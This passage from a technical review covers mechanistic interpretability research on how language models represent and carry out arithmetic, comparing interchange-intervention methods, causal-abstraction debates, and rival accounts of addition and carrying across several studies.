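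In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate such cases by checking which pairs of inputs can exchange values successfully in both directions. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate expressions of the form "(A and B) or C", where each part was true half the time. They looked for a place in the model that held the final answer and found one with an IIA of about 0.78.

The inputs fell into two groups. In one, "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. In the other, "A and B" was true, so the answer was true whatever the value of C. Swaps usually worked within each group but often failed between groups. This suggests that the network held only C at that place. If A, B and C are independent, a place that holds only C should give an IIA of about 0.81, close to the observed figure.

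Li and colleagues then treated "A and B" as a separate variable, found where the network represented it, and repeated the process. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", although the two formulas give the same answer on every input.

They found a similar split in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to say, for example, who filled a cup. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name from it. Only 24% of pairs passed the test in both directions. The algorithm fitted well when the relevant statement was first, second, third or last, and badly otherwise. This difference barely showed in the model's accuracy, which was above 98%.

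To check that the groups did not arise by chance in the sample, Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which group a new input belonged to. Among the inputs that a classifier placed in the well-explained group, IIA was 90% when the classifier used the statement's position and 98% when it used features of the model's internal state.

A high IIA within a group can be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city. IIA was only 14% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Moving "Spanish" from one Spanish-speaking city to another shouldn't change the answer, so a swap that moved nothing relevant would also produce a high IIA.

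### Dividing inputs among several causal models

Pîslar and colleagues use a *combined causal model*, which applies different causal models to different inputs. For example, it might add *X* and *Y* first when *X* is at most 3, add *Y* and *Z* first when *X* is 4 to 6, and add all three at once when *X* is larger. The researchers use the results of the swaps to set such boundaries, rather than choosing them in advance.

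For each causal model, they build an *evaluation graph* with a point for every input, which means 1,000 points for the sums. Each pair of inputs allows two swaps, since either can be the base. The line between them has a weight of 1 if both swaps match the causal model's prediction, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. With *n* inputs, the IIA is the average weight:

IIA = 2 × (sum of weights) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

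Checking every possible group of inputs would take far too long, so they assign inputs greedily:

1. Choose a minimum IIA, λ.
2. For each causal model, rank the inputs by their number of connections in its graph. Add them to a group in that order, as long as the group's IIA stays at or above λ.
3. Keep the causal model with the largest group and assign those inputs to it.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs, and give any that no causal model can explain to the trivial model.

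The eight sums that use only 1s and 2s illustrate this. In one causal model's graph, the weights add up to 8 out of a possible 28, for an IIA of 0.29. With λ = 0.4, the method keeps five of the eight inputs, and the IIA among those five is 0.45. The other causal model has no successful swaps among the remaining three inputs, so the method assigns them to the trivial model. The combined model therefore covers five-eighths of the inputs.

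There is a trade-off between *faithfulness*, measured by IIA, and coverage, the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Pîslar and colleagues call coverage strength. Assigning every input to the trivial model achieves perfect faithfulness but explains nothing. A single detailed causal model used for all inputs explains a great deal if it is right, but some of its predictions are likely to fail. At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when λ was between 0.9 and 1, but combining them made no difference at 0.8.

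Combining causal models gave large gains in a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions such as "not ((not True) and False)". At layer 10, with λ = 1, no single causal model covered more than half of the inputs. One combination covered 75%. It assigned some inputs to a causal model in which the layer holds only whether a "not" comes directly before the first truth value, and others to one in which the layer has already applied that "not". Another combination, whose second causal model had also applied the "not" outside the brackets, covered 88%.

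Some of this improvement comes from the method itself. A combination can't cover fewer inputs than its best single member, because the method starts with that member's group and adds to it. The method also uses the same swaps to form the groups and to score them, and it scores only swaps within a group. Lower thresholds are also easy to meet because there are only two possible answers. At λ = 0.8, every causal model, single or combined, covered all 64 expressions.

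### Different algorithms or different stages

The network may use the same algorithm on two inputs in different groups, but have got further with one of them by the layer the researchers examined. At layer 7, it might already hold *X* + *Y* for 2 + 3 + 4, but still hold *X* and *Y* separately for 9 + 8 + 7. If it then added *X* and *Y* at layer 8, it would be using the same algorithm for both sums at different speeds. Word frequency may have a similar effect in the copying task, where Pythia models settled on rare words in later layers than on common ones.

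Pîslar and colleagues mainly describe their candidates as stages of one computation. The results for logical expressions fit this interpretation well. The network could first register the inner "not", then apply it to the truth value, and then apply the outer one. This procedure is valid because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". All the causal models in the 75% and 88% combinations are stages of this procedure, so these results are not evidence that the network uses more than one algorithm.

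Finding both *X* + *Y* and *Y* + *Z* would be stronger evidence of different algorithms, because neither sum is a step towards the other. Researchers could follow each input through the layers to tell whether the groups reflect different algorithms or different stages of the same one. If the network is running one algorithm at different speeds, inputs in the "*X* alone" group at layer 7 should join the "*X* + *Y*" group at a later layer. If they skip that group or join the "*Y* + *Z*" group, the algorithms probably differ.

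A difference in speed could still affect generalisation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so an algorithm that needs more layers for harder inputs could run out of layers on a long sum.

### Comparing quantities with units

Researchers can also use swaps to test rival algorithms against each other. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven Qwen and Olmo models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A model could convert both quantities to the same unit and then compare them, or it could compare number with number and unit with unit, then weigh the two results.

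Both methods can be exact. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the numbers, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the sizes of their units in metres. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the quantities is

(log *r*₁ + log *s*₁) − (log *r*₂ + log *s*₂) = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂)

The left side describes converting the lengths to a common unit before comparing them, and the right side describes comparing the numbers and the units separately, then combining the results. In the example, measured in base-10 logarithms, 110 cm has the larger number by 1.96 and 1.2 m has the larger unit by 2, so 1.2 m is larger overall by 0.04. A model that represents these two differences only roughly would usually get easy comparisons right but make more errors on close ones like this.

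The models were less accurate on close comparisons. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but 75% to 79% when the two were within a factor of about 1.6.

Sasaki and colleagues then fitted simple linear models to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer to the other. For metric lengths, the table shows the share of the variation in that preference (*R*²) that different kinds of information explained.

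| Information used | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| True difference between the quantities | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each quantity in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences in number and unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The last row is the best evidence that the model uses rough rules. In close comparisons, the true difference explains almost none of the variation in the model's preferences, while two crude facts explain about three-quarters of it.

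To test cause and effect, they used DAS to look for four sets of intermediate values and swap them between prompts. Suppose one source prompt asks about 3 m and 2 km, and another asks about 5 km and 9 km. To test the separate-comparison method, they would take the number difference from the first prompt and the unit difference from the second. The first number is larger and the units are the same, so the model should choose the first quantity if it uses this method. To test the conversion method, they would take the first quantity from the first prompt and the second quantity from the second. The comparison is then 3 m against 9 km, so the model should choose the second quantity if it converts units.

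They also ran a version in which every set faced the same pairs of base prompts and target answers, so that none had easier cases. The IIA, averaged over three layers, was:

- 0.891 for the number difference and the unit difference;
- 0.808 for the two quantities in a common unit;
- 0.805 for the number difference and the two units separately;
- 0.777 for the two numbers and two units, all separate.

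Chance IIA was about 0.5 in the main experiments, because only half of the swaps should have changed the answer. When Sasaki and colleagues exchanged the sources for the two values, or used random rotations, IIA fell to about chance. The number and unit differences also scored higher than the alternatives in other models, with other units and with different numbers of axes.

These swaps support the claim that the models compare numbers and units separately, but they don't show that the comparison is rough. The causal model in the test adds the exact differences, so it would always give the right answer. The evidence for rough rules comes from the linear predictions and the errors. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that they compared a limited set of candidates and did not identify the full mechanism.

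The pattern is the same for metric and imperial units and for length and mass, which suggests that the models use a similar procedure for all these subtypes, but one that is unreliable for close comparisons.

### Whether any algorithm can fit any network

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if researchers may use any reversible map between the network's internal space and the algorithm's variables. They proved that a suitable map then exists for any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

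- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- in every layer, some internal state leads to each possible answer;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order;
- the network does the task correctly.

Roughly, this works because each input leaves a distinct internal state. A flexible enough map can assign each state whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires, and match each swap to a state that produces the predicted answer. A researcher could fit column addition to a network that looks up every sum in a table, so perfect IIA would no longer be evidence that the network uses carries.

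Their experiments show that such maps can be found in practice. The task was to name the person who receives an object, and the algorithm's intermediate value recorded which of the two people was giving it. They trained small reversible neural networks as the maps, which reached nearly perfect IIA on Pythia models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task at all. The maps also fitted the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. In these cases, the map must have supplied much of the computation.

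With linear maps, by contrast, IIA on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model rose during training roughly in line with the model's accuracy, and approached 100% only when training was complete. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from this that linear maps reveal what the model has learned. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

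Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but dispute that it makes causal abstraction useless. They think a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense without the algorithm being a good explanation of what the network does. Their example uses a logic circuit, but the same argument works for addition. A network could add *X*, *Y* and *Z* in one step, and separately record *X* + *Y* without using it. A researcher can define *Z* as the total minus the recorded value, then "change *X* + *Y*" by altering the recorded value and the total together. The answer will always match step-by-step addition, although the network doesn't add step by step.

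Restricting the map can rule out some of these cases. No rotation of the two stored values in this example would produce the right answers, so DAS would not wrongly identify this network as one that adds step by step. Linear maps will also probably find values that the network uses, because later layers can easily read linearly encoded information.

But Geiger and colleagues don't think linear maps are always the right choice. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, which a linear map would miss. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form.

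Their main reply is that a good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If the child has learned a general algorithm, they should also manage with arrows in place of faces. Sutter and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation matters, and one of their experiments supports this, since a map trained on one set of names had low IIA when tested on another. Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps, had more success predicting a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task.

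Success on some new inputs doesn't guarantee success on all of them. A comment on the post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that an algorithm can fit a network perfectly on inputs 1 to *n* and fail on input *n* + 1. Researchers therefore have to assume something about how networks behave on untested inputs to extend a result from short sums to longer ones.

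A useful control is to train the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights. If the IIA is similar, it probably comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. The random rotations in the quantity study are a weaker control, because Sasaki and colleagues didn't train them.

For addition, researchers could learn a rotation for the carry using only four-digit sums, then apply it unchanged to eight-digit sums. They could also swap carries between sums of the two lengths. These tests should succeed if the rotation isolates a carry that the model uses at both lengths, but fail if it is overfitted to the four-digit sums. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might use the same algorithm for longer sums but store the carries differently.

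## The procedures found inside models that do arithmetic

Researchers can use interchange interventions to test an algorithm only after someone has proposed it. Several groups have proposed algorithms for addition after examining the neurons, attention heads and internal vectors of models that add. The proposals differ, partly because the groups studied different models and different ranges of numbers. Some of the algorithms could work on sums of any length, others only on sums like those the researchers tested.

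### Rules for ranges, remainders and digit patterns

Nikankin and colleagues found their "bag of heuristics" in four language models. They used numbers from 0 to 300 and only problems whose answer is a single token. In Llama3-8B, they could reliably read the answer from the residual stream only at the final position and from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so they concentrated on the MLP blocks in those layers. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to answer correctly.

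They recorded how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers, then compared the results with a list of simple rules:

- a *range rule* covers problems in which one of the numbers, or the answer, falls in an interval such as 150 to 180;
- a *remainder rule* covers those in which it leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5;
- a *pattern rule* covers those in which it has certain digits in certain places, such as a 5 in the tens place;
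- an *identical-numbers rule* covers problems in which both numbers are the same.

To decide whether a neuron follows a rule, they counted the problems the rule covers. If it covered 1,000, they took the 1,000 problems on which the neuron had the most effect and counted a match if the rule covered at least 600 of them. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons they examined for each operation follow at least one rule. The standard is fairly loose, because a neuron can match a rule and still respond to many problems outside it.

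A neuron that responds to a property of the answer can directly raise the scores of answers with that property. One neuron is most active when a sum is between about 240 and 270, and it most strongly raises the scores of the numbers from 250 to 259. A neuron that responds to only one of the two numbers being added doesn't have enough information to favour an answer, but later neurons can use its output. For example, one neuron in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. If both numbers leave that remainder, their sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

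Each answer depends on several rules at once. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that implement one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. In another test, they disabled neurons that implement the rules covering a given problem, which reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons for unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer, a few hundred in all, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

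In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more neurons had rules covering the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right, so a shortage of rules does not seem to explain the errors. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons together boosted the right answer slightly less, partly because a neuron does not always respond to a problem its rule covers.

This procedure is the same for every problem in the sense that each neuron whose rule covers the problem adds its boost, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. But a rule that boosts answers from 150 to 180 does not boost 403, so the model needs more range rules to cover more numbers. The study included only numbers that fit in one token.

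### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a third, Llama3.1-8B, add numbers from 0 to 99. They describe a procedure that seems much more like a single algorithm.

They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and around four circles. A full turn of the circles takes 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The representation of a number *a* is a weighted combination of

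*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle, as in the clock algorithm that Zhong and colleagues studied in small networks. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Steps in a full turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less any full turns | What it says about the answer |
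|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it ends in 95 |

The carry needs no separate step because the 100-step circle already combines tens and units. But 96 + 99 gives the same four totals as a sum of 95, since 195 also ends in 95. The model needs the line to distinguish 95 from 195, which requires only a rough estimate of size.

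Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing the model's internal vector for the first number with the nearest vector on the fitted helix. In activation patching at the best layer, the original vector raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix version and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on three of five other tasks, including division by 5, so it probably leaves out some of the information about numbers that the models contain.

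In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the final position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out how the middle blocks combine the two helices. They suspect that the blocks use identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

They also found that the sum's helix influenced the answer less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they accept that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses.

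Rotation and the bag of heuristics may describe many of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to one point on the 10-step circle is active for every sum with a certain last digit, so it looks like a pattern rule. A neuron that responds to the part of the 100-step circle near 95 might be active for sums from 85 to 105, so it looks like a range rule. The activations of the most important neurons in GPT-J do rise and fall regularly as the numbers change, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by checking whether a neuron that is active for sums around 95 is active again around 195, as it should be if it responds only to position on the circle.

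The rotation account also covers a limited range of numbers. All four circles return to their starting point after 100 steps, so larger numbers would require a larger circle or a much more precise line. GPT-J's internal vectors change abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. The model got 80.5% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' study, which went up to 300. The larger numbers may not explain the whole gap, because Kantamneni and Tegmark also added instructions to their prompts that improved accuracy.

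### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), the study found two parallel paths for addition, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that finds its last digit. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) describes the same circuits as a mixture of lookup tables and size estimates.

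For 36 + 59, the size path might narrow the answer to between 88 and 97, while the other path looks up 6 and 9 and finds that the answer ends in 5. Only 95 fits both. This works as long as the size path narrows the answer to ten or fewer consecutive numbers, since each last digit then occurs at most once.

That condition is easy to meet for two-digit sums but not for long ones. For a sum of two eight-digit numbers, the size path would have to be accurate to about one part in ten million. A model could still use the two paths on long numbers by splitting the numbers into short groups of digits, but it would then need a way to carry between groups.

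### A separate circuit for each digit

Baeumel and colleagues propose that language models handle units, tens and hundreds separately and in parallel, even when a three-digit number is a single token. They first looked for neurons that respond to a particular pair of digits. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column, so a neuron that handles units should respond similarly to all three.

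They then swapped the activity of these neurons between sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578, and 261 + 512 is 773. When they moved the units neurons' activity from the second sum into the first, the model answered 573, which has the second sum's units digit and the first sum's other digits. The table shows how often a swap changed the answer in exactly the intended way.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
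|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These are the best results from several ways of choosing the neurons, and the separation is far from perfect. Swapping the units neurons in Llama3-8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points, but raised that of the intended answer by only 31. Another 11 points went to the answer that also had the second sum's tens digit, and about 30 went to answers that were not a digit-by-digit mixture of the two sums.

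The digit circuits are also large, together including an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in each Llama3-8B layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The main reason for the difference is probably that Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons by how well their activity distinguished between digit pairs, whereas Nikankin and colleagues selected those with the largest effect on the answer.

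Baeumel and colleagues used only sums without carries in their main experiments, but they report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. The model uses largely different neurons for units, tens and hundreds, so it seems to have learned single-digit addition three times. Llama3-8B splits a six-digit number into two three-digit tokens, and it might use the same three circuits for each token. Researchers could test this by identifying the circuits with three-digit sums and then swapping their activity between six-digit sums.

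### Looking one digit ahead

According to *The Lookahead Limitation*, language models anticipate carries with a rule of thumb that checks only the next column to the right. If the digits in that column add up to 8 or less, it can't produce a carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, it must. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on columns further to the right, and the model picks at random whether to carry.

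The rule works for 36 + 59, because 6 + 9 is 15 and the carry is certain. It fails for 147 + 255, because the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer could be 3 or 4 depending on whether the units digits produce a carry. The study tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both read and write one digit per token, on groups of 100 sums. The table shows how often they got the first digit right.

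| Tens column | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 9, no carry from the units | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| 9, with no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |
| 9, with a carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |

The errors occur where the rule predicts, but there are fewer than it predicts. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in the last two rows. Always carrying, or never carrying, would raise accuracy in one of these rows and lower it in the other, but both models score above 50% in both. They must therefore have some information about the units column when they write the first digit.

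The breakdown by column total is better evidence for the rule than the overall score. The rule's predicted overall accuracy, 97.4%, is close to the models' actual scores of 94.6% to 98.0%, but that prediction is based on all 19 possible column totals being equally likely. In random sums, a total of 9 comes up one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to 95%.

Llama3-8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and it made no errors on the two difficult groups. With six-digit numbers, its accuracy dropped sharply when a carry started in the second token's tens column and had to pass through that token's hundreds column into the first token. The same kind of carry can therefore be harder for the model when it crosses between tokens than when it stays within one. Grouping sums only by whether they contain a carry would hide this difference.

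A model could apply the lookahead rule to every column of a sum of any length, but it would make a mistake at about one column in twenty. If the mistakes were independent, it would get 20 carries in a row right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With four numbers to add, the carry can be from 0 to 3, and 9 of the 37 possible totals in the next column leave it uncertain, compared with 1 of 19 for two numbers.

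### Carrying as rounding

Wen and colleagues explain the same kind of error differently, as a failure to round a continuous estimate of the carry correctly. They call the exact value that the model has to estimate the *carry potential*. For a given column, it is

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

where *r*₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the total in the one after that, and so on. For the tens column of 36 + 59, Φ is 15/10 = 1.5, which rounds down to a carry of 1. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, it is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, which also rounds down to 1, but only just.

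Assuming that the model's estimate includes some random noise, Wen and colleagues write the chance of an error as

P(error) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

Here δ is the fractional part of Φ, σ is the size of the noise, and *Q*(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is greater than *z*. With σ = 0.05, the chance of an error is practically zero for 36 + 59 and about 34% for the first digit of 147 + 255.

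They tested the formula on Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. Errors clustered around whole-number values of Φ, and a curve with noise σ = 0.05 explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed a similar pattern. The noise in Qwen3-4B rose to 0.12 when it added four numbers and 0.25 when it added five. The first and last digits of the answer did not follow the pattern.

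Wen and colleagues also provide some causal evidence. Pushing the model's last-layer vector toward a higher or lower carry changed the answer accordingly. In their examples, a small push was enough when Φ was close to a whole number, while values further away needed a larger one. They also trained small classifiers to read the column total and the carry from the same vector. Combining the predicted column total with the true carry gave the correct digit 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the true column total and the predicted carry. Most of the model's errors therefore seem to come from the carry.

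The rounding and lookahead accounts make similar predictions for many sums, but they disagree about some:

| Sum | Tens column | Φ for the first digit | Error predicted by lookahead | Error predicted by rounding, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 + 151 | 10 | 1.02 | 0% | 34% |
| 241 + 151 | 9 | 0.92 | 50% | 5% |

The noise may differ for sums of only two numbers, but rounding should still make the first sum harder, and lookahead should make the second harder. The groups in *The Lookahead Limitation* can't be used to separate these two effects, because each group mixes sums with many values of Φ.

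Rounding applies the same steps to every column, however long the numbers are. But Wen and colleagues find that the noise grows with the number of digits as well as the number of addends. If so, a model could use one procedure throughout and still become less reliable at each step as sums get longer. This could explain the steep drops in accuracy that Hou and colleagues found.

### Small models trained only on arithmetic

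Small transformers can learn an exact procedure. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 of them from scratch on addition, subtraction or both. Each had about ten million parameters, usually in two or three layers, and used one token per digit. Twenty-nine made fewer than ten errors in a million problems, and 27 of those could add.

Quirke and colleagues worked out the following procedure from the models' internal values:

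1. For each column, find the last digit of the total, ignoring any incoming carry.
2. Mark the column as "carry" if the total is 10 or more, "no carry" if it is 8 or less, and "uncertain" if it is 9.
3. Replace each "uncertain" with the result from the column to its right, repeating this until no uncertainty remains.
4. Add the resulting carries to the digits from step 1.

For 36 + 59, step 1 gives 8 for the tens and 5 for the units. The model marks the units column "carry" and the tens column "no carry", so neither column is uncertain. Adding the carry to the 8 gives 95. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so that column is uncertain until the model uses the "carry" from the units. The final answer is 402.

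The procedure is exact no matter how many consecutive columns sum to 9. The models that learned it can solve 5555555555 + 4444444448, where a single carry passes through nine columns. The carry potential for the leading digit of that answer is 1.0000000003, so even slight noise would make rounding unreliable.

A one-layer model learned only part of the procedure. It got about 99% of five-digit sums right but failed when a carry passed through two or more columns, giving 0901 for 555 + 446. It behaved as if it used the lookahead rule but assumed that a column summing to 9 never produces a carry. Extra training on long carries did not fix this in one-layer models, but the larger models learned to handle long carries when 60% of their training problems came from a set of unusually hard cases. Such cases are rare in random sums, which may partly explain why language models rely on less exact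 methods.

Quirke and colleagues used an automated search for the steps in every model. It checked whether attention heads and MLP blocks read the right digits, worked in the right order and affected the answer when disabled. All 27 accurate addition and mixed models had the same core steps, but they differed in which head did each step and in the number of backups.

They also tested whether the parts they identified were enough. A *node* here is one head or MLP block at one token position. In a five-digit addition model, they kept 48 of the 152 nodes and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its original accuracy. When they used outputs from other sums instead of averages, it retained 62%. When they kept a random set of 48 nodes, it retained none in either test.

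In two models that could also subtract, the identified nodes retained 89% and 92% of the accuracy on addition, but only 19% to 66% on subtraction. The search had missed several heads that can substitute for one another. Restoring about ten nodes raised the subtraction figure to at least 94%.

The search looked for steps that the researchers had already described, so it alone could have missed a second procedure running alongside them. Keeping only the identified nodes gave better evidence that the models rely mainly on these steps, but the researchers tested this in just a few models. In four models, Quirke and colleagues also confirmed the carry step by swapping internal values. Changing only the relevant carry changed exactly the digit that depended on it.

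Each model learned arithmetic on numbers of a single length, from 5 to 13 digits among the accurate addition models. The core steps they share are therefore evidence that separate models learn the same procedure for different lengths, but not that one model uses it for all lengths. Each model does use the same procedure for sums with no carries, isolated carries and long chains of carries.

### How far the accounts conflict

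The main studies overlap surprisingly little in what they tested:

| Study | Main models | Numbers in the addition problems | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | two, from 0 to 300 | up to 3 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | two, from 0 to 99 | up to 3 |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama3, Olmo 2 7B | two, with three digits each | up to 3 |
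| *The Lookahead Limitation* | Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B | two to eleven, mostly with three digits each | 1, or up to 3 for Llama3 |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | three, with ten digits each | 1 |
| Quirke and colleagues | small purpose-built models | two, with 5 to 15 digits each | 1 |

Some of the differences are only in how the procedures are described. A model that uses circles to represent numbers will contain neurons that look like remainder and pattern rules. Rough size and last digit also correspond to the line and the 10-step circle, though nobody has shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents numbers this way. Whether to call the result an algorithm or a collection of rules depends partly on how much detail one examines, as it did with the clock and the pizza.

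The two accounts conflict more over the tens digit. When a sum has no carries, a model with a separate circuit for each digit should get the tens digit from the two tens digits alone. If the model uses the 100-step circle, the units also affect the angle from which it reads the tens. Swapping the units neurons in Llama3-8B usually left the tens digit unchanged, but changed it often enough to suggest that the circuits are not fully separate.

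The accounts conflict most clearly on carrying, since the small models' procedure is exact and the other two are not. But one model may use different methods at different points in its training. When Wen and colleagues examined Quirke and colleagues' addition models, a partly trained model made errors near whole-number values of Φ, as the rounding account predicts. In a fully trained model, the internal states for different digits were more clearly separated. Models may therefore use rounding before they learn an exact procedure, at least when they are small.

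Even if a model applies one procedure to every input, that procedure may fail on longer inputs. A bag of rules can treat all sums up to 300 in the same way but contain no rule that covers a sum in the millions. The lookahead rule applies at any length but is never fully reliable. Only the small models' procedure is both exact and independent of length when written down as steps, and the trained networks may have learned to carry out those steps only at the digit positions they saw in training.

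None of these studies follows a single language model's procedure from short sums to long ones, so they can't explain why the circuits Sun found in Gemma-2-2b vary with the number of digits. Gemma-2-2b reads each digit as a separate token, so the rules and circles other researchers found in models that read an entire number as one token may not apply to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model of this kind needs additional steps to put the digits of a number together.

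## Which learned procedures extend to longer or unfamiliar inputs

Sun's argument that a finite model with a separate procedure for every length must eventually fail applies to addition and equally to parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. It needs three premises:

- each procedure works at only one length, or over a limited range of lengths;
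- each procedure takes up some capacity that the others can't share;
- the model's capacity is finite.

Suppose a model has two billion 16-bit parameters, or 32 billion bits in all, and handling each length takes a million bits that no other length uses. The model can then handle at most 32,000 lengths, so it must fail on at least one length between 1 and 32,001 digits, though that could be a length nobody ever tries.

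The premise about sharing is the most doubtful. A model's procedures for four-digit and eight-digit sums might share a table of single-digit sums and a carrying step, and differ only in how they find the digits. If the model also had a general rule for finding the digits, it would need nothing extra to handle more lengths, and we would normally say it had one procedure.

The argument also doesn't prove the converse, that a model with a single procedure will succeed on longer inputs. The procedure may be wrong, like column addition that ignores carries. Even with a correct procedure, the model can run out of capacity. For example, a model that adds in columns has to tell the columns apart. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that a transformer whose position vectors have a fixed width can effectively distinguish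 only a limited number of positions, however many vectors it has.

### Programs that work at every length

With fixed weights and no position encodings, a transformer already defines a function on sequences of any length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, illustrate this with a counting task. Given the prompt "2 5 >", the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. It can do so by following three rules:

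1. Find the start and end numbers in the prompt.
2. If the last token is ">", write the start number. If it is the end number, stop.
3. Otherwise, write the last number plus one.

None of these rules depends on the length of the sequence. Zhou and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 50 numbers, and the models counted almost perfectly up to 100.

To predict which other tasks would behave like this, they used a restricted version of RASP, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Their version, RASP-L, has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving one to find the middle of the prompt.

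The *RASP-L conjecture* is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program exists for the task, and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | yes | near perfect at twice the training length |
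| Copying, no repeated tokens | yes | perfect at 50 tokens after training on up to 40 |
| Finding the most frequent token | yes | median accuracy of 50% at 60 tokens after training on up to 10 |
| Sorting | yes | strong at 50 tokens after training on up to 35 |
| Copying, two token types | no | failure |
| Addition | no | no better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
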